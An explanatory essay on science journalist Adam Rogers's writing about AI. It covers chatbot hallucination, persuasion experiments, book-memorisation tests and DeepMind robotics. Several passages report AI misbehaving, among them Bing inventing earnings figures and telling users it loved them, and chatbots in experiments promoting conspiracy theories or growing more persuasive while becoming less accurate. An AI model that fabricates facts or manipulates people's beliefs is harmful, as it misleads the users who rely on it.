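# Adam Rogers on AI hype and the leaders of the tech industry

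## Rogers's career and his writing on AI

Adam Rogers is an American science journalist who spent most of his career at the technology magazine Wired. He also wrote two popular books, one on the science of alcohol and one on the science of colour. He began covering AI only in the early 2020s, as a technology correspondent for Business Insider, and has written a handful of articles about it. Some are about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the people who believe what chatbots tell them. Others are about the leaders of the technology industry, especially OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the ideas behind their promises. Rogers covers both subjects as a science reporter and has no training as an engineer.

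### From Newsweek to Scientific American

Rogers graduated from Pomona College in 1992 with a degree in science, technology and society, a field that studies science and engineering as social activities with a history. In *Book Talk* (2021), an interview in Pomona College Magazine, he said his formal training in science amounted to slightly more than half of a biology degree. He also said he didn't realize his journalism was still work in his college subject until someone pointed it out much later. He has a master's degree in science journalism from Boston University.

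He reported for Newsweek for nine years, first in New York and then in Washington. Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism, lists his subjects there as science, technology and medicine, though Knight Science Journalism's *Adam Rogers '03* (2015) describes the Washington job as a mix of news, technology and politics. In 2002 he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a year as a Knight fellow, on a programme that lets working journalists study science. He bought books on whatever looked interesting and read late into the night. City planning, urban ecology and the neuroscience of colour vision kept coming up in his reading and in lectures. That year he also heard that Wired wanted an editor who could handle scientific subjects.

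Rogers joined Wired in 2003 according to one conference biography, Sched's *Adam Rogers*, or in 2004 according to another, ScienceWriters' *Adam Rogers*. He stayed for 18 years, working at various times as science editor, articles editor, deputy editor and senior correspondent. He also wrote for and appeared on the television programme Wired Science. Insider, as Business Insider called itself for a time, then hired him as a senior tech correspondent. Eighteen years at Wired would put the move in 2021 or 2022, and he was at Insider in 2022, when he talked about internet search on the design podcast 99% Invisible.

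Rogers covered a wide range of subjects at Insider. He wrote about LED streetlights that turned purple in cities across North America, probably because of a manufacturing error. He also wrote about the possible influence of brain parasites on start-up culture and a plan by technology investors to build a new city north of San Francisco. His subjects included the politics and philosophy of Silicon Valley, as Roush (2025) noted in *Senior tech correspondent Rogers among the BI layoffs*, which reported on 29 May 2025 that Business Insider had laid him off. Rogers has since written for Scientific American about SpaceX's exploding Starships, drone delivery, the disorder in American science and how to send a message to future civilisations. One of his articles there is about AI in robots.

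### The science writer

Rogers's best-known work before AI was about a fungus, alcohol and a dress. "The Angels' Share", a feature for Wired, investigates a black fungus that covered a Canadian whiskey warehouse. It won him a 2011 Kavli Science Journalism Award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His book *Proof: The Science of Booze* followed three years later and was a New York Times bestseller. It won a prize from the International Association of Culinary Professionals and was shortlisted for the PEN/E.O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award, according to Alta's *Adam Rogers*.

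In *Proof*, Rogers follows alcohol from the yeast that makes it to the liver enzyme that breaks it down. He told Kirkus Reviews that understanding how something works "connects you to it better". In the same interview, he said the biggest distillers insist that their whisky still comes from traditional craftsmen in the back woods when it comes from a factory, though he called it a beautiful factory. He also got some friends very drunk to test reputed hangover cures, which he later called a stupid idea.

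Rogers reached far more people when he explained a phone photograph of a dress that people online disagreed about in late February 2015. Some saw the dress as blue and black, and others as white and gold. Rogers recalled in 99% Invisible's *Full Spectrum* that he thought little of the picture until Wired's executive editor sat down beside him and said the dress was obviously white, while Rogers saw blue. He could write the explanation quickly because he had studied colour vision at MIT, and on 27 February he explained it again on the New York radio station WNYC.

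His explanation rests on colour constancy, the ability to see an object as having the same colour under different lights. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the light source, so the brain estimates the colour of the illumination and subtracts it to recover the colour of the surface. The photograph gave poor clues for that estimate. Viewers whose brains assumed bright, whitish midday light saw a blue dress, while those whose brains assumed shadow or a low sun attributed the blue to the light and saw a white dress. Researchers later put the real dress in a black room under adjustable LED lamps and found that they could control which colours people reported by imperceptibly removing some wavelengths from the light.

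Rogers had his own hypothesis about why people argued so fiercely over the dress's colour. When people look at the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit, their brains flip back and forth between the two. With colour, he suggested, the brain picks one and locks in, so anyone who reports the other seems insane. Rogers still thought the question had a correct answer. There is a real dress, he said, and it is blue. His first essay on ChatGPT is about a related problem, why people trust something that is often wrong.

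*Full Spectrum: How the Science of Color Made Us Modern* (2021) grew out of Rogers's long-standing obsession with titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, paper, plastics and pills, which he had come across as a young reporter at Newsweek. Much of the book is physics, chemistry and neuroscience, but he also discusses the World's Columbian Exposition, the fair that Chicago staged in 1893 to show off American technology and achievement. Its architects wanted to evoke the permanence of imperial Rome, so they covered sheds of metal and glass with a plaster-like material and made everything white, although Greek and Roman buildings had been full of colour. Rogers interprets the result as a statement that white men ran the country. This is science, technology and society as his college taught the field, and it is probably the closest his earlier work comes to his later articles on Silicon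 Valley's beliefs.

By then he had also grown less confident about what explanation can do. He told Pomona College Magazine that ten years earlier he would have said it was up to him to make readers understand. He still thought so in 2021, but he had come to think that people lacked a more basic sense of who scientists are and how anyone knows that one claim is more likely to be true than another.

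### Search, before and after ChatGPT

Rogers came to chatbots through his work on search engines. In 2022 he published "Why Search Sucks" at Insider, and he set out its themes in 99% Invisible's *Search and Ye Might Find*. Google's original method, PageRank, treats a page as a better source if more pages link to it. Rogers loved the idea and compared it to the way ants reinforce a trail. Google could also draw on an enormous record of past searches, since only about 15% of the searches it receives on a given day are new. Email search works badly partly because it has no such record. Shops use search for different purposes, and may put first the products that are overstocked, on sale or that the manufacturer has paid to promote.

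His account of how Google answers questions is the part most relevant to AI. Google had moved from ranking pages to using statistics to pick out and display a single answer, and Rogers thought that users had learned to respond with "Oh, well, that must be the answer, then." He contrasted this with the reference librarian, who helps people work out what they are looking for and may send them to another room of the library. He noted that many people were already using Google to search only Reddit, the discussion site, because human beings answered the questions there. Writing about the language technology that Google had announced in 2021, he described a back-and-forth with a search engine that "actually understands language", an advance on matching keywords, but within about a year he was calling ChatGPT a con artist.

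In between, ChatGPT was released and search companies rushed to add similar programs. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, which was at first open only to a small group of testers. Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, built on the same technology as ChatGPT, and opened it to the public with a waiting list for full access. Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, promised a chatbot of its own. Scientific American reported the following week that users would now get a direct answer or a conversation instead of a list of links.

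Public demonstrations by both American companies, Google and Microsoft, contained false statements. People noticed Bard's mistake at once, and Semafor's *Why don't search engines integrate ChatGPT-like bots in more helpful ways* reported that it cost Google billions of dollars in market value. Microsoft's errors went unnoticed for days, until the AI researcher Dmitri Brereton found that the new Bing had invented figures in its summaries of company earnings and suggested bars in Mexico City that did not exist, according to *Google and Microsoft Both Announce AI-Powered Search*. Bing's chatbot also told users it loved them and angrily denied basic facts, and Microsoft soon restricted it to reduce the odder replies.

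Direct answers also posed a commercial problem, because search engines make money from advertisements that people see and click, and someone who has a satisfying answer may click on nothing. Google still began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of its results page in 2024. It later added AI Mode, a chatbot form of search that WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes as a big success by the company's own account. The single answer that worried Rogers in 2022 is now a standard part of the world's most popular search engine.

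### How a large language model works

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text, its training data, to predict what comes next. GPT in ChatGPT stands for Generative Pre-trained Transformer, as Communications of the ACM explains; a transformer is a neural network design in which each prediction can draw on all the earlier words in a passage. In training, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this across all the training data.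 To write, the model chooses a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers turn this text predictor into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers.

That penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text that people wrote, not on whether the text is true. Much of that text is accurate, so a model that predicts it well will complete many sentences correctly. But the training data may contain little about an obscure date or a small company's profits, and then the likely-sounding continuation may be wrong. The model produces it anyway, as fluently as it produces everything else. A false statement that a chatbot presents as fact is called a hallucination. Training on people's ratings can reduce hallucinations, though it can also add to them if the raters prefer a full answer to an admission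 of ignorance. Connecting the chatbot to a search engine helps, since it can then work from a document, but it can still hallucinate, as Bing did in 2023 when it made up figures in summaries of earnings reports.

### The articles on AI and on tech leaders

Six articles by Rogers relate to AI or to the beliefs of the people who fund and build it. The first is about search in general and is probably the earlier piece on the subject that he mentions in the con-artist essay.

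- "Why Search Sucks" (Insider, 2022). Rogers asks why people cannot find things online, whether on the public web or among their own emails and photographs.
- "ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we're suckers for trusting it" (Insider, 2023). Rogers asks why people trust chatbots that make mistakes.
- An article on ChatGPT's secret reading list (Insider, 2023). Rogers reports on a preprint, a research paper made public before peer review, by Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, who worked out which books OpenAI's models had memorised.
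- "The mind of Sam Altman" (Business Insider, late 2024 or January 2025). Rogers goes through Altman's large body of writing to find out what Altman believes.
- An article on Peter Thiel, the investor (Business Insider, no later than May 2025). Rogers connects the American technology industry's turn to the political right with Thiel's thinking.
- "Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump between robot bodies" (Scientific American, after May 2025). Rogers reports on an attempt by Google's AI laboratory to run its Gemini models in humanoid robots.

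## Why people trust chatbots that make mistakes

Rogers wrote *ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we’re suckers for trusting it* (2023) shortly after Google and Microsoft announced their search chatbots. He takes it for granted that the chatbots will get things wrong, and tries to explain why people who know this will believe them anyway. He suggests it is because the chatbots have the search companies' authority behind them, they write fluently, explanations feel good, and people are lazy. He calls this speculation, and admits that nobody really knows why anyone believes anything.

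### From likely sentences to gullible readers

Google's researchers had warned the company about "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words and may produce something false or offensive. A team at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, pointed out that a language model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may not be correct. Rogers relies most on this point, and it is right, because the penalty in training doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. He then goes much further, writing that chatbots are "not actually intelligent. They are lying dumbasses."

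Rogers argues that people learned to trust search engines because they brought some order to the internet, so people are more likely to believe a false answer from Google than a false post on Facebook. Joe Vitriol, a political scientist at Lehigh University who studies disinformation, gave him two different predictions. The first was that people will treat a chatbot like any other source and accept whatever suits their existing opinions. The second was that naive users may consider a chatbot more credible than any human source and forget that it can be as biased and mistaken as a person. Rogers builds on the second prediction. If only the first is right, a chatbot is no more dangerous than ordinary search results.

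Rogers also thinks the form of an answer affects whether people believe it. People pass on beliefs through language, and a well-phrased idea can seem more convincing than a clumsy one. A chatbot writes in paragraphs and calls itself "I", although there is no person there. He suspects this will make its answers feel human enough to seem truer to a casual reader.

Rogers's claim that people fall for chatbots because they love explanations is less well supported. Some research suggests that people prefer simple, general explanations, while other research suggests that they prefer detailed ones. A meta-analysis of 61 papers found that stories help in emotional matters, but people prefer plain facts about public policy. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who teaches a course called Explaining Explanations at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogers he didn't believe there was any consensus. If researchers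 don't know what makes an explanation attractive, they can't show that chatbots' explanations have that quality, and Rogers says only that they seem to.

Rogers worries most about laziness. Users may know that chatbots make mistakes and not care, because the answers are usually right. That will change only when a wrong answer hurts them, for example by sending them to the wrong airport for a flight or by leading them to install a light switch badly and start a house fire.

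### What Rogers takes from Gopnik and Clifford

Watts had also recommended a paper to Rogers when he was working on a story about conspiracy theories, "Explanation as Orgasm" by Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to a reviewer of *Explanation and Cognition*, a book that includes a version of the paper, Gopnik argues that people have a drive to explain things, much as they have a sex drive, and that evolution made both pleasurable because both are useful. In her account, people feel "hmm" when they look for a cause and "aha" when they find one.

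Rogers describes the "hmm" and the "aha" as two separate cognitive systems. For Gopnik they are feelings that accompany a single system, which forms theories about the world. The error barely affects Rogers's argument, which needs only Gopnik's further point that people can have the feeling without having worked anything out. Someone may wake at 3 a.m. with what feels like a brilliant insight, write it down, and find in the morning that the note makes no sense. A fluent answer from a chatbot might produce the same feeling.

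It might, but Gopnik's theory gives this only limited support. She argues that the pleasure evolved because it usually comes with a true picture of causes, so an "aha" is some evidence of truth, though weak. Not all explanations are pleasing, either. *Explanations as orgasms*, a commentary on her paper, gives the example of learning that unconscious drives cause one's own behaviour. Gopnik was also writing about children and scientists, who test things.

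Rogers's remedy comes from the English mathematician William Clifford. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford imagines a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. He collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty, and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because what matters is how he formed his belief. Rogers takes from Clifford the ideas that people enjoy the sense of power that comes with feeling they know something, and that what humanity hands down is "questions rightly asked" and methods of answering them. Rogers concludes that chatbots will offer easy answers, which are not what people should be asking for.

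Rogers could have made more use of Clifford's pages on testimony. Clifford argues that we should accept someone's word only if we have grounds for thinking that the person is trying to tell the truth, has had the chance to find it out, and has used that chance with good judgment. He complains that most people settle for less and believe a good man about things the man cannot possibly have known. Rogers sees a very similar danger in Google's name. Users may have good reason to think that Google doesn't want to mislead them about a flight, but that gives them no reason to think its chatbot has the right airport. By Clifford's test, users would still have grounds for relying on a chatbot for a kind of question on which it has a long and good record.

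### The Stanford experiment

Rogers describes only one experiment on AI, which social scientists at Stanford had just released as a preprint. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) later reported the full results of three survey experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. For the first, the researchers had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in all public places. They gave 50 ordinary people the same task and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message.

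Each participant rated the ban on a scale from 0 to 100, read one message and rated it again. Some read a GPT-3 message, some read a human-written one, and some read a GPT-3 message that another person had picked out of five. A control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The researchers repeated this with a ban on assault weapons. Their third experiment covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, and did not include human-written messages.

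Compared with the control group, readers of GPT-3's messages moved 3.6 points towards the smoking ban, 1.8 towards the weapons ban and 3.2 towards the policies in the third experiment. Readers of the human messages moved 3.4 and 2.4 points on the two bans. Rogers is right that GPT-3's messages were as persuasive as the human ones, but he doesn't mention that both had small effects. His joke that the chatbots never stopped until their subjects were convinced is also misleading, because each subject read a single 200-word message.

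Rogers also reports that people who preferred the chatbot's articles complained of too much anecdote and imagery in the human ones. In the published experiments, each participant read only one message, so nobody could compare the two kinds. Bai and colleagues found that readers of GPT-3's messages rated the author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than readers of the human messages rated theirs. Those impressions may partly explain why the messages were persuasive, though the researchers warn that their analysis is weak evidence about causes.

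Some details count against Rogers's account. "I" and related words made up about 0.01% of the words in GPT-3's messages, compared with 0.66% in the human ones, so a first-person voice can't be what made GPT-3's messages work. In the weapons experiment, about 94% of those who read a GPT-3 message thought that people had written it, so those readers were not deferring to a machine, let alone to Google.

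### Chatbots as persuaders since 2023

Researchers have since tested chatbots in live conversation, which is closer to what worried Rogers, and the chatbots have become much better at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate task, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

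The AI seems to have won by quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views would move than the number of accurate claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reported earlier experiments with 76,977 people, found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. This evidence supports Rogers's guess that chatbots would win people over by sounding well informed.

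*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Vitriol thought people might be especially susceptible to AI in this way, but the reason was different. People saw no point in arguing because they thought the AI couldn't change its mind, not because they considered it an authority.

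The strongest evidence against alarm is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

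Even the effects of open persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power of chatbots in studies has not appeared outside them at all.

This evidence doesn't fully answer Rogers's worry, because the people in the field experiment already had opinions about economic policy, which the chatbot had to overcome. Someone who asks for a departure time or which airport to go to has no existing view to compare with the answer.

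### Whether chatbots are intelligent

Rogers claims that chatbots are not intelligent and that they are unreliable. He treats these as a single claim, but one has held up much better than the other.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI models have also improved on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that each require one exact number as the answer, so a model can't solve them by writing something that merely sounds plausible. Models scored about 2% when the test began in December 2024. By the summer of 2026 Claude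 Fable had reached 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

A program trained to predict text can do this because the training penalty doesn't limit what the model may compute to reach a prediction. Suppose a text contains "47 times 86 is", followed by 4,042. A model could memorise a few such sums but not millions of them, so past a certain point the way to reduce the penalty is to multiply. Much of what people write is like this, because the next line of a proof or a program depends on reasoning that the writer may not have written down. Training isn't guaranteed to produce the right computation, and a small model with little data may learn a crude shortcut instead.

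Developers also go beyond prediction when they train models. They give models problems whose answers software can check and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so the training rewards correct answers. Software can also check a model's work after training. Lean, for example, rejects any proof step that doesn't follow, so a model can try many plausible steps, most of them wrong, and keep the few that are valid.

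Rogers is right that likely sentences are not always correct, but it doesn't follow that a machine trained to predict them lacks intelligence. He might reply that intelligence requires understanding or consciousness, which no proof can demonstrate. However, he doesn't define intelligence, and his evidence is that chatbots make mistakes, which intelligent people also do.

### Whether they are reliable, and whether anyone checks

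His other claim has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Riemann work in its introduction, then shows models failing at questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

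Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Anyone who asks a chatbot many questions a day will soon get a wrong answer, even if the error rate is small. But the researchers picked questions on which a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the test is a poor measure of the invented facts that bothered Rogers in 2023.

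*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from prediction training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a stated level of confidence. With t at 0.75, an error loses three points, and a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Rogers's explanation of the errors is therefore correct but incomplete. Prediction training produces many of them, but the way developers score their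 models also helps them persist.

It is harder to establish whether users know about the errors and don't care. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They may be indifferent to errors, or they may sensibly not bother to check trivial facts such as an actor's age. Rogers fears that people will also skip the check when a mistake would have serious consequences, but a count of clicks doesn't distinguish those cases from the trivial ones.

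There is better evidence for a different problem, which is that people can't tell when to check. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative, and came away with more trust in AI.

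Corrections did reverse the damage, though, which is hard to explain if people simply don't care. This suggests that Rogers's advice to ask better questions puts too much burden on the reader. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

### Liars, bullshitters and con artists

Rogers calls chatbots liars, "bullshit engines" and con artists as if these were the same insult. The programmer Simon Willison's blog also carried a complaint that Bing gave "a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company". But Clifford had already distinguished someone who lies by knowingly saying something false from someone who is ignorant or mistaken. A "lying dumbass" would have to be both about the same fact. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt later added the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A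 con artist, by contrast, means to deceive and expects to profit.

Of the three, "bullshit" comes closest to describing a program whose training penalty doesn't depend on whether its output is true. It fits less well now that developers also reward correct answers. Costello and colleagues quote a review that found that fears of a "bullshit generator" had not come true, at least for well-known scientific topics. Their own result supports this finding, because an instruction to be accurate would be unlikely to work on a model that could not tell true claims from false ones.

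"Con artist" works as a title but describes chatbots poorly. Rogers offers no evidence that a chatbot intends to deceive anyone, and his argument doesn't depend on it. By his account, users believe the answer because it appears under Google's name, and Google decided to put it there.

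## How Rogers uses research to examine AI

Rogers's essay on chatbots as con artists is mostly argument, with one experiment to support it. A few months later, in May 2023, he wrote an article for Insider that starts from a single study. OpenAI doesn't disclose which books it uses to train its models, but Chang and colleagues had found a way to tell which novels the models had memorized. Rogers treated the result as ChatGPT's reading list and asked how those books affect its outlook.

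### A test with hidden names

The researchers' worry was practical, because scholars of literature were starting to use OpenAI's models to analyse novels. Suppose a scholar wants to test whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, can date a novel from its prose. If the model has memorised the novel, a right answer doesn't show that it could date an unfamiliar one.

Chang and colleagues collected 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. From each they took 100 random passages of 40 to 60 tokens, each containing one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and told the model to supply it. A book's score is the share of its 100 passages for which the model gave the right name.

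In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator takes some questions out of her backpack and silently curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly identified the hidden name as Kate, although nothing in the passage points to it. One of the researchers took the test using only what was in the passages and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%.

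GPT-4 supplied the right name in 57 out of 100 passages from George Orwell's *1984*, and ChatGPT did so in 30. The researchers also tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and it got none right. BERT's score indicates how often a model would guess the right name simply by knowing English.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% | 0% |
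| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% | 0% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 20% | 1% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% | 13% |

The researchers could check BERT's score for *Fifty Shades of Grey* against the model's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4. Google had trained BERT partly on a collection that its makers described as free books by unpublished authors. The researchers found *Fifty Shades* in that collection, along with a novel by Dan Brown, so the test had correctly identified a book from the training data.

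BERT is a weak baseline for the other books because it is a much less capable model and might miss clues in a passage that GPT-4 could use. GPT-4's scores on less famous books are better evidence. It averaged 2.0% on novels from English-speaking countries outside the United States and Britain, and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. If GPT-4 could work out names from the context, it should have done so with those books too.

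### What a high score means

GPT-4 scored highest on novels published before 1923, averaging 24.4%. Science fiction and fantasy came next at 23.5%, compared with 5.4% for horror, 3.3% for bestsellers and 2.6% for Pulitzer Prize nominees. Of the 20 books still in copyright on which GPT-4 scored highest, 12 were science fiction or fantasy, including *Dune*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

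The most likely reason is that people copy and quote these books online. Chang and colleagues took short strings of words from each book and counted how many web pages contained them. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for strings from the first Harry Potter novel and 41 for strings from *A Game of Thrones*. The rank correlation between a book's Google count and its GPT-4 score, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly, was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the counts and the scores, since popular books appear more often on the web and probably also in the book collections developers use for training.

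A high score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI gave the model a copy of the book. Some of the matching web pages contained whole books, but others were reviews on Goodreads or study notes on sites such as LitCharts and Course Hero. The researchers chose passages at random, so a few famous quotations can't explain a score of 57%, though a large number of excerpts, summaries and quizzes might.

The model may not need to have seen the passage. If it recognises Wonderland, "Alice" is an excellent guess, which probably explains much of that book's 98%. Someone who knows *1984* could likewise guess Winston from a mention of telescreens. The human score of 0% doesn't rule this out, because the researcher who took the test was not allowed to use knowledge of the books. The test measures how familiar a model is with a book, so "memorised" may overstate the result.

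Rogers's explanation of the test, which Diamond quotes at length in *ChatGPT is basically a Gen X'er who stopped reading in 12th grade*, is mostly careful. He writes that a higher score made it "likelier" that the book was in the training data, and he distinguishes books that a model has memorised from those it merely learned from. He also compares the test to quizzing a high-school English student. The comparison may fit better than he intended, since a student can pass a quiz by reading a study guide instead of the book, and a model might likewise score well after training only on text about the book.

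Later research has produced more direct evidence of memorisation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose internal numbers are public and found that even the largest had not memorised most of the books tested. But one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Scattered quotations from these books could hardly explain such complete memorisation. Developers' sources of books have also become a legal matter. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

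### Whether the list makes ChatGPT a nerd

In *ChatGPT’s secret reading list*, written for Insider's newsletter, his colleague Siu (2023) summarised Rogers's conclusion that so much science fiction makes ChatGPT a nerd. Rogers also examines how it affects the chatbot's frame of reference. Chang and colleagues instead concluded that scholars should prefer models whose training data is public. They asked whose stories inform these models, but said that any account of how the memorised books affect a model's behaviour could "only be speculative".

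GPT-4's wrong answers are the best evidence for Rogers. When it guessed a character's name wrong, it was about four times as likely to give a name typical of the books it had memorized best as one typical of the books it had memorized least. So the novels a model has memorized do affect its responses to other fiction. But this finding is only about characters' names, and a model could overuse the name Harry without reflecting the attitudes of people who like Harry Potter.

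The researchers also gave the models two tasks that a scholar might set. The first was to estimate a novel's year of publication from a 250-word passage. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the most familiar tenth of the books and 14.5 years for the least familiar tenth. It may have recognised the familiar books and recalled their dates. The second task, judging how much time passes in a scene, depends more on reading the passage. GPT-4 did better on familiar books, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths instead of tenths. If familiarity with a novel barely changes how a model reads a scene from it, there is less reason to think that it changes the model's outlook on everything else.

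A more basic problem with Rogers's conclusion is that the researchers chose the books. They tested only fiction, so the list can't include the news, textbooks, computer code or online arguments from which a chatbot also learns. ChatGPT may well have a nerdish frame of reference, but a test limited to fiction the researchers picked can't establish that.

The article is still good science journalism in one respect. Rogers found a study in which outsiders examined something a company wouldn't disclose, and he explained the scoring clearly enough for a reader to question his interpretation. He later returned to science fiction's influence on AI when he wrote about Altman's tastes.

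### DeepMind's robots

Three years later, Rogers wrote about Gemini Robotics 2, AI software for controlling robots. Its makers were eager to talk. The article, *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, appeared in Scientific American on 15 September 2026. The previous version of the software moved humanoid robots mostly from the waist up. The new one also moves the legs and runs on several different machines, including Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik.

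Rogers explains why this is difficult. Engineers used to program a robot's every motion, which worked on a car assembly line but failed in a messy room. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, told him that such robots only repeat motions, so everything around them may need to be in place to the millimetre. With machine learning, a robot can try a task over and over, in the real world or in a simulation, while software reinforces what works. Large language models trained on enough data can apply what they learn in one setting to another. DeepMind wants robots to do the same, so that a skill carries over to a new task or a new body.

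He also explains why videos of acrobatic robots are a poor guide to progress. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, told him that a robot has to understand its own body to do a backflip, but has to understand the world to scramble eggs.

Rogers is less rigorous about what the robots can do. He writes that the software lets them fetch snacks, tie knots and change lightbulbs. DeepMind had published success rates, and Antipov (2026) reported some of them in *DeepMind хочет создать один «мозг», который можно пересаживать между роботами* two days after Rogers's article. Apollo 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Changing a bulb requires both, so if the two results are independent, the robot would change a bulb on the first try about a third of the time (0.92 × 0.36 ≈ 0.33). It picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of trials and from the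 floor in 45.7%. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also pointed out that DeepMind's own figures show that the robots are slow and clumsy at delicate work.

The headline's claim that one AI brain can jump between bodies also needs explaining. Antipov says the "brain" is several models. One turns camera images and written instructions into movements, a second plans tasks with many steps, and a third runs on the robot itself. DeepMind ran an identical copy of the first model on two versions of Apollo with different hands and on Franka Duo, a two-armed machine. That is an achievement, but a model trained on data from all three robots could do it without being able to control a fourth. The third model is better evidence of transfer, because DeepMind can usually adapt it to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of extra training.

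Antipov credits Scientific American's article with the further point that AI models have vast numbers of images to learn from but very little data on touch and force, so a robot can see a grape without feeling it start to slip. This might explain why screwing in a bulb is so much harder for a robot than taking one out, since a person finds the thread largely by feel. But Scientific American has also reported on 15 household challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who expected robots to need years to complete them. Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had done 11, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows. Systems that rely on cameras alone were doing better than Holson had expected, so the lack of touch data may matter less than it seems.

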